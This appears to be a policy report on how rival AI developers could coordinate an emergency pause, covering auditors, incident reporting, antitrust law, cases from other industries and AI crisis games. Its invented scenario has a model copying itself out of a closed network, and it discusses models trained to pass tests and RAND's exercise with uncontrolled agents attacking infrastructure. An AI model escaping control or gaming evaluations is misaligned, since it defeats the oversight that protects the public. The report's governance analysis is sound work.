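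OpenAI took two months to sign its agreements, and thezvi argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge, so a reader who remembered only the accord would think the company had fully kept its word.

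### How supporters and critics read the year

Supporters see the appeals as the start of a change in what companies expect of each other. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that broad agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously. Thezvi wrote that the July statement had made him noticeably more hopeful that humanity would survive. Amodei says one company's promises can influence others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in those practices.

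The example of the evaluators fits his account, since Altman matched Amodei's commitment within hours and OpenAI later delivered part of it. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a safety practice because they think it will please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about why people chose Anthropic. He also points out that a company that races in order to set a good example encourages others to race.

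Critics disagree about what is wrong. Some think the companies want too much influence. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argued that outside audits will remain voluntary and under company control until the companies make their commitments firm and public. Others think the companies are offering too little. Soares wants much blunter language about extinction, and thezvi complains that Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely but does not explain how he would find out.

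Amodei's position has also become less clear. In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but by November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible if he now means a pause without China. Thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The answer matters to rivals because a company that would refuse even a universal pause is not playing an assurance game, so assurances that others would pause would not persuade it to stop.

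The timing of the decisions favours the critics on training and the supporters on access. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed a problem that its staff had found in its own systems, and its leaders would have had strong reasons to act even if no rival had said anything. Without the promises of 12 September, it is much harder to explain why two secretive companies gave outsiders desks and laptops. Anthropic's delay falls between these two cases. Whether it decides to begin pretraining in January, and whether METR is free to report what the extra weeks achieved, will be better evidence than further essays.

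## How would an emergency pause by several companies work?

A pause by several companies needs rules that all of them have accepted beforehand, whereas Anthropic set the length of its own delay and can end it alone. In its June 2026 research, Anthropic said a joint pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds these conditions sensible but warns that they make a pause look more like an illegal agreement between competitors.

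*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), the most developed plan, proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, every company with a similar model should pause too.

### Five steps

1. Test. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.

2. Pause. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays planned training runs and holds back similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research.

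3. Notify. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same steps with their own similar models.

4. Investigate. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.

5. Resume. Work restarts only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is that the plan doesn't specify what counts as failing or which models count as similar. If "similar" means equally capable, companies that are behind can keep training and catch up. If it means built in the same way, nearly every company has to stop, including those whose models are too weak to be dangerous.

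### From public pressure to a legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last row of the table is based on Felstead's assessment of the risk under US antitrust law, which protects competition between companies.

| | Voluntary pause | Agreement between developers | Shared auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
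| How do rivals find out? | From published results | The developer tells them | The auditor tells them | The regulator tells them |
| Who enforces the pause? | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The auditor | The regulator, with fines |
| Who ends it? | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |
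| Antitrust risk | Low | High | Medium | Low |

A voluntary pause needs no contract or new law, but each company can choose a test that its own model will pass. A contract is firmer, but a company could decide that breaking it is worth the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue. They think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause, but for now they consider a shared auditor the most promising version, because every company would face the same tests and thresholds.

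The main obstacle is that companies would have to trust one organisation with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. If they hired different auditors instead, each company could look for a lenient one, and the auditors would struggle to agree on equivalent thresholds. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals could serve as the shared auditor. That group is now METR, which works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. To run a joint pause, it would also need contracts that let it tell one client about another's failed test and require both companies to stop.

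### A failed test, hour by hour

Suppose five companies have hired the same auditor. The scheme has no timetable, so the times and figures below are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The auditor tests whether Company A's new model can copy itself out of a closed network. The agreed limit is one success in 20 attempts, and the model succeeds six times. |
| 09:30 | Company A stops training the model and disconnects it from every network. |
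| 10:00 | A second team at the auditor rebuilds the test on different computers and repeats it. |
| 14:00 | The model succeeds five times in 20, and the auditor declares a failure. |
| 14:30 | On a call with all five companies, the auditor announces that a model has failed the self-copying test, lists the kinds of model that count as similar, and sets 20:00 as the time to stop. |
| 20:00 | The companies stop training similar models and restrict access to those already on sale. |
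| Tuesday, 09:00 | The auditor's staff inside each company check that the training runs have stopped. Company E argues that its model isn't similar. |
| The next nine days | Company A investigates, and the others run the same test on their own models. |

The call makes the failure common knowledge, and the fixed time means nobody has to wait to see who stops first. The auditor doesn't have to reveal how Company A built its model or what it plans to release.

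The second test is meant to catch false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and the first test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 tests, it would flag 45 dangerous models and about 48 safe ones, so roughly half the alarms would be false. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, requiring a model to fail both would leave about 41 true alarms and two false ones. But the companies would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%.

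In the example, Company A stops after the first result and its rivals stop only after the second. This seems a good compromise, because losing five hours of training at one company does far less harm than a mistaken pause at five companies. Alaga and Schuett worry that repeated warnings about harmless models would make people ignore a justified one. They also argue that the threshold for a pause should be very high, because stopping is so intrusive that it should be rare.

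A company might also fail a test on purpose to trigger a pause, either to hold back its rivals if it is ahead or to gain time if it is behind. Alaga and Schuett reply that open testing methods would let other researchers spot this, and that any one employee could expose a fraud involving several teams. An independent auditor would make such fraud harder still, but companies could also cheat in the other direction by training a model to pass. To prevent that, the auditor would have to keep some of its test questions secret, which would make the results harder for outsiders to check.

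### Could a company keep training?

By Tuesday, Company E has a reason to keep training, because four rivals have stopped and it may be able to overtake them. The auditor could settle the dispute about similarity by running the self-copying test on Company E's model. Secret training is harder to deal with. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, giving an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff, and asking cloud providers to restrict computing power during a pause. Cloud restrictions would do little to stop Google, which runs its own data centres.

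An auditor also needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. It can compute a hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's internal numbers, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. The comparison reveals a substitution, but routine updates change the hash too, so each update would need another check. The comparison also can't detect a second model that the company has hidden.

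Even honest companies could improve their methods on smaller models during a pause, then make a sudden leap in capabilities when it ended. Alaga and Schuett would therefore restrict capabilities research as well as large training runs. Because some safety work also makes models more capable, they suggest limiting the data and computing power it uses and capping the capability gains. An auditor would find those limits hard to enforce, but this matters much less in a ten-day pause than in one lasting several months.

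Developers outside the scheme may ignore the call. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears of Chinese companies catching up were exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, noted that US export controls limited China's access to chips, and argued that fear of the Chinese government gave companies there less reason to build frontier models. The argument about fear of the government now looks weak. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The argument that pauses would be short is still reasonable for a pause of a week or two. A long pause would need Chinese companies to take part, or at least a way to see what they were doing.

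### When can everyone start again?

The other four companies will probably want to restart before Company A does. If each decides for itself, the first to resume can set off the race again. Voting adds to the antitrust risk, because competitors would be deciding together when to resume production. So it is simpler to let the auditor decide, provided everyone has agreed on the standard in advance.

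Meeting that standard takes more evidence than raising the original alarm did. Suppose Company A changes its model, and the new version fails to copy itself in all 20 attempts. A model that still succeeds one time in ten would also fail all 20 about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 attempts with no successes, assuming the attempts are independent. Six successes took a morning to find, but showing that success is now much rarer could take days, and the result would apply only under the test conditions.

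The companies must also decide whether to restart together. If Companies B, C and D may resume as soon as their own models pass, they have a good reason to cooperate with the tests. But Company A then falls behind the others for finding the problem first, and may not look as hard next time. A common restart date removes that penalty but keeps models that have already passed idle.

A sensible compromise would be for the pause to expire after ten days unless the auditor publishes a reason to extend it. This would reassure companies that a rival or an official couldn't make a temporary stop permanent. It would also press the auditor to finish in time, so the companies should agree in advance that an unfinished investigation justifies an extension. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no such rule and took 18 days to work out what would end the controls.

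### Filing plans before the emergency

Mengesha has proposed a Scenario Response Registry, in which companies and agencies would say in advance how they would respond to hypothetical emergencies. A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the emergencies. In one, a model might have copied itself out of a developer's network but be unable to improve itself yet, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

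Frontier developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan with a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. Company B might write that it will stop training similar models within six hours and assign 40 engineers to search its records if an agent copies itself outside any developer's network. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and test how the plans worked together.

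Reading all the companies' plans together could reveal problems that don't show up in any single plan. If every company plans to pause only after others have, each plan looks cooperative on its own, but no company will ever start. The authority could then ask one company to go first, or name an official whose announcement would be the signal for everyone.

The registry would reduce uncertainty about what other companies will do, but not about where the danger begins. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments as evidence that an unclear threshold makes people doubt that others will act. An unclear threshold can also make it in each person's own interest to withhold contributions whatever the others do, as in the earlier token example. Knowing a rival's plan therefore helps a company that would pause if others did, but not one that would prefer to race regardless.

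The proposal's financial incentives are more useful for the second kind of company. Participants could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. A bond worth more than a company could gain by continuing to race alone would remove the temptation to do so, provided someone could establish that the trigger had occurred. Companies with good plans could also receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts.

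Companies have reasons to resist filing precise plans, which limit their freedom and weaken their position in later negotiations. They might also file impressive plans that they can't carry out or don't intend to, and officials could mistake a full registry for real preparation. Mengesha accepts these risks but argues that starting now with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one. A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The exercises matter most, because a company that has never practised its plan may discover only during an emergency that the plan doesn't work.

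### Who hears about an incident now?

The existing channel between rivals is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta but not xAI, agreed to voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Alaga and Schuett had wanted the forum to go much further and make members report failed tests to it and pause when it told them that another member's model had failed.

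Legal duties to report run from companies to governments:

| Rules | Who receives the report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
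| The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay under the Act, and two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

None of these rules requires anyone to tell a competitor. California keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, so a competitor might not learn of an incident until months later, and even then might not know which company was involved. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report candidly, but it may also keep the companies best able to check for the same fault from hearing about it.

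Most of the deadlines are also too slow for a joint pause. The EU code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. In the invented example, all five companies would have stopped within 11 hours. California's reporting duty under SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to Company A's failed test, because it mostly covers harm that has already occurred and models that deceive their developers outside a test designed to provoke deception. A separate duty to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use would be too infrequent to help in an emergency.

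### A line between Washington and Beijing

After their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and create an emergency channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November, they had not announced a start date for the channel. Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described a channel that the governments could use to warn each other about rogue AI agents anywhere in the world, or to explain that an autonomous system's action was not a deliberate attack.

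In remarks released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not give a start date for the U.S.-China alert channel or explain how the governments would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The governments scheduled their next talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

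After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement doesn't specify when to send a warning, but it may make one easier to believe, since each side has more reason to think the other did not let a machine start an attack.

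Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a Chinese company's systems without doing damage, that would justify a call by Triolo's standard, but Washington might wait under Chan's.

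Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure line between Washington and Beijing, modelled on the Cold War link with Moscow, along with mandatory safety standards and reporting of serious failures in the United States, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The domestic measures are at least as important as the line, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Even a fast line could inform Beijing but would not commit Chinese developers to stop, and China suspects that proposals to pace AI development jointly are a way to hold it back.

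### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and selling products.

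Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, because most of the victims would have no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers can't count on that, and a company that lost a case could have to pay three times the damage.

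In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit claims that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A court may well decide that similar public statements by rival leaders on the same day did not amount to an agreement. But the case gives companies a reason to say less to one another just when each needs to know what the others intend.

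The safest designs avoid any promise between rivals. Each company can publish its own conditions for pausing without discussing them with the others. A company that discovers a danger can describe it without mentioning a pause or urging anyone else to stop. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would view a plan to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a plan to slow down together.

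These precautions remove much of what makes a joint pause work. Rivals who receive only a warning learn about the danger but not whether anyone else will stop. Commitments, checks and penalties would assure them that others will stop, but Felstead observes that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A shared auditor partly solves the antitrust problem. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid it. Felstead considers this design easier to defend than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still lead another to reduce its output. A company that knows its rivals have signed the same contract has nearly as much assurance as a direct promise would give it, and a court could recognize this.

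### Do companies need an exemption?

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Current and former officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor Lina Khan thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

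Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse. Such suspicion has a precedent. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for it. AI companies could similarly turn a common safety standard into a promise not to compete on safety.

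David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same antitrust division, believes the law already allows agreements that prevent a catastrophe. Clubic reports that he relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which lets companies limit competition if a legitimate joint project requires it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is less confident, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why the companies made it. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence.

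In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts, whom it quotes anonymously. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another thought any explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance.

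People who see no need for an antitrust exemption have a strong case when it comes to warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could probably describe an escaped agent's methods to its rivals on the same basis, as long as it left out prices, customers and strategy. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

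Guidance is weaker protection for a pause itself, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. Congress could protect companies from both, either by passing a narrow exemption or by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Felstead prefers the requirement, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but doesn't expect Congress to act soon. The same reasoning would favour a government order to all five companies over a private agreement, provided officials had clear authority to issue the order.

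Before an emergency, companies can still use the Justice Department's business review process to describe a planned arrangement and ask whether the department would challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. A written plan for a shared auditor, with a fixed trigger and an expiry date, would give him a specific proposal to assess. The companies need an answer before a test fails, because their lawyers won't be able to get one between 14:30 and 20:00.

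## What do other industries' emergencies and simulated AI crises show?

Rival banks have had to act together on a shared danger, sometimes within days, and so have aviation regulators, biologists and chipmakers. In each case, the participants had to guess what the others would do, though none of them faced a dangerous AI model. Officials and company staff have also rehearsed AI emergencies in games and exercises.

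### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients. It bet on small price differences between bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* explains that the fund borrowed so heavily that its failure could have spread to other firms and markets. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on its debts. The fund had counted on gains from some bets to offset losses on others, but nearly all of them lost money at once. On 2 September its partners told investors that it had lost 52% since January.

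More than 75 firms had contracts with the fund and could close them out if it defaulted. A firm that did so at existing prices would have lost little or nothing. If they all rushed to do so, prices would move sharply against them and some could lose billions. Each firm could therefore afford to wait only if it expected the others to wait. McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that he worried less about those firms than about markets seizing up for everyone else. He described how the bank brought the main firms together:

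| September 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 18 | McDonough called senior Wall Street figures, and all of them raised the fund's troubles unprompted |
| Sunday 20 | New York Fed and Treasury officials visited the fund and learned the outlines of its positions |
| Tuesday 22, early morning | Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan met at the New York Fed's invitation, and UBS joined them later |
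| Tuesday, 7 p.m. | The four firms worked out terms for a joint rescue |
| Tuesday, 8:30 p.m. | A wider group of 13 firms met to discuss it |
| Wednesday 23, 10:50 a.m. | The talks stopped because other investors had offered to buy the fund's holdings |
| Wednesday, soon after 1 p.m. | The offer had fallen through, and the talks resumed |
| Wednesday, about 6 p.m. | Fourteen firms agreed to put in money, and two refused |

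The firms put in about $3.6 billion and took control of the fund. This took them less than two days from their first meeting, partly because three or four of them settled the terms before a larger group joined. In Weber's experiments, too, large groups coordinated better when they grew from a pair that had already coordinated successfully.

The New York Fed had also seen the fund's main positions, which were far larger than other firms had imagined. Nobody at the meeting had to rely on a competitor's guess about the danger. The officials offered no public money or guarantees, so no firm could hold out for a subsidy.

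Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades, was one of the two firms that refused. It benefited from the calmer markets without paying for them, but the rescue still worked because the other firms could make up the missing money. That made the rescue an easier problem than a weakest-link game, such as stopping the training of a dangerous model, where rivals can't make up for a company that continues.

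McDonough said that no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, likewise described the New York Fed's role as simply making an orderly outcome more likely. Both were defending a controversial decision, though. The Federal Reserve had no authority over the fund, but it supervised some of the banks in the room, and a bank might reasonably have wondered whether its supervisor would hold a refusal against it.

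Ten years later a similar meeting failed. On Friday 12 September 2008, US officials called the heads of Wall Street's main firms to the New York Fed to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers. By Sunday the firms were willing to finance its worst assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest. But British regulators would not let Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday. The firms and US officials had largely agreed, but they needed permission from regulators who weren't at the meeting. American AI developers could face the same problem if a pause depended on a Chinese company or the Chinese government.

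### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, less than five months after a Lion Air jet of the same type crashed in Indonesia. Within three days, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft without anyone calling a meeting. Any country could ban the aircraft from its own airspace, but regulators usually followed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified it.

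China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 Max 8, on 11 March. Fortune (2019) reported that the United Kingdom and Australia then broke with decades of convention by acting without the FAA, and the European Union's regulator joined them. The FAA maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. On 13 March Canada grounded them too, citing satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two crashes but didn't prove them. The United States reversed its position and grounded the jets hours later, according to The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019). Aviation Today (2019) noted that by then it was the only country where the planes were still flying.

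This looks like Granovetter's chain of thresholds. A regulator that grounds a popular aircraft alone will look foolish if the aircraft is safe, but each new ban lowers that risk for the next regulator and makes holding out harder to defend, because the countries still allowing flights would be blamed for another crash. However, the evidence was changing too. The FAA attributed its reversal to new findings from the crash site and better satellite data, and some regulators might have responded to the evidence even if no other country had acted first.

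It probably mattered which countries banned Boeing's jet. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing jet, so others could suspect its motives. Britain and Australia had less to gain from embarrassing Boeing, so their bans were more informative. Similarly, rivals would learn more from a pause by an AI company that is about to overtake them than from a pause by one that is falling behind.

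The FAA, the regulator with the closest relationship to Boeing, was the last to act. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reported that Boeing still professed complete confidence in the aircraft when it recommended suspending all 371 of them. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency later worked with Boeing, foreign authorities and review panels to identify seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. The early bans were therefore justified, although the regulators who imposed them knew little about these issues at the time.

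A grounding is also much easier to check than a pause in training, because airlines can't fly passengers in secret and anyone can follow a flight online. Regulators needed only a strong suspicion to ground the planes, but ending the ban took 20 months. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and shown that it was safe.

### Two pauses in biology

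Biologists have twice stopped their own experiments when no law required it. In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues could now join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might spread disease, and they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk. The academy sought help from Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist.

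In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. These limits resemble Schelling's "no gas" because a researcher could tell whether an experiment was covered without measuring how dangerous it was. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and stood to lose more than most.

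There are no known violations of the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched its risk. They still ruled out some experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, openly argued for ending the pause without such rules, but he did not defy it.

Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on the same public funders, and scientists gain little from a discovery until they publish it. AI companies, by contrast, can profit from a model without ever revealing how it works. The dangers turned out to be much smaller than some had feared, and regulators later relaxed the rules, so the case shows that researchers can stop together but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

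The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers. A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work to allow time for public discussion.

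The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers had set an end date but no standard for judging when it was safe to resume, and 60 days was too short for governments to write new rules. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their conditions, but those in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, still had to wait. A joint pause can therefore leave some participants behind others, as could happen to Company A in the invented AI example.

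The pause also set the two leading teams back relatively little, because they had already done the experiments and written the papers, both of which appeared in full during the pause. An AI developer could similarly propose a pause just after finishing its largest training run, and its rivals would have good reason to question the timing.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Sometimes companies have to work together to keep a secret rather than to stop something. In June 2017 Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Horn had found that wrong guesses left traces from which a malicious program could work out passwords and other private data. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, affected most of the world's computers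 and phones.

Chipmakers, operating-system developers and large cloud providers all had to write fixes, and the first fix released would show attackers where to look. They planned to reveal everything on 9 January 2018. Google usually publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, but agreed to wait more than twice as long. Other research teams found the same flaws independently, so the secret was less secure than it seemed.

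The plan held for seven months but failed in its last week. The programmers who maintain the Linux operating system do much of their work in public, so outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusually large change. The Register, a technology news site, published the outlines of the story on 2 January. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned, with many fixes ready.

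Those outside the group did worse. Several smaller cloud providers and operating-system projects learned about the flaws late or from the news, so they had to start work when attackers could already read the details. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's cyber emergency team before the leak because it knew of no attacks. Some of Intel's early fixes made computers restart unexpectedly, so it asked customers to stop installing them.

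For an AI emergency, the case supports first warning the companies that can fix the problem, then telling the public. It also shows who gets left out when the largest companies choose whom to warn. Hugging Face would probably not have been on their list in July 2026.

### Where the cases agree

| Case | Who had to act | Who brought them together | From warning to joint action | Who held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
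| Hedge fund | 16 financial firms | New York Fed | Three weeks, with under two days of group talks | Two firms |
| 737 MAX | More than 40 regulators | Nobody | Three days | The United States, until it was last |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories worldwide | Berg's committee | 13 months | Nobody known |
| H5N1 | 39 leading researchers | The researchers themselves | One month | Nobody known among those who signed |
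| Processor flaws | Three chip designers, then many other companies | Google's researchers and the chip designers | Seven months | Nobody, but the news leaked |

In every case except the 737 MAX, a small group worked out a plan before asking others to join. The New York Fed was credible because it had no competing fund to protect and had inspected the problem. Berg's committee had a stake in the outcome, but it was credible because it was asking its own members to give something up. For AI, a shared auditor would resemble the New York Fed, while a statement by rival developers would be closer to Berg's letter.

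In most cases, participants could also see whether the others had acted. Firms paid money into the fund, airlines grounded planes, and biologists would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get credit for it. AI companies have no equally simple way to show that they have stopped training.

The value of publicity varied across the cases. Publicity strengthened the grounding because each regulator could see the others act, and Berg's committee needed it to reach laboratories all over the world. Early publicity about the processor flaws would have helped attackers. The bankers negotiated in private about a danger the markets already knew of. An AI emergency might require both a public announcement that companies are stopping and a private exchange of the details an attacker could use.

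How much holdouts mattered also varied widely. The hedge fund's rescuers managed without two firms, and an American refusal to ground the 737 MAX would not have made European skies more dangerous. But a single laboratory that released a new pathogen could have harmed everybody. The most dangerous AI failures would be closer to the pathogen case, and the only evidence here about such cases comes from small communities of scientists who knew each other.

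### Playing out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about the race to build very powerful AI. Four teams typically play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four or five hours. Its designers also made an online version but consider in-person games more instructive.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, presumably because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it.

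TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session whose 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The players chose the ban, but the moderator decided that the risk of invasion increased. If a game's rules or moderators make racing dangerous, a disastrous race shows mainly that the players raced and can't establish how dangerous racing would really be. The 43 games are also less independent than they sound, because the same small group designed the game and interpreted the results.

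### RAND's simulated emergencies

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises that begin when something has already gone wrong. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants across the four runs were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts, many of them from RAND.

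The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, a week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

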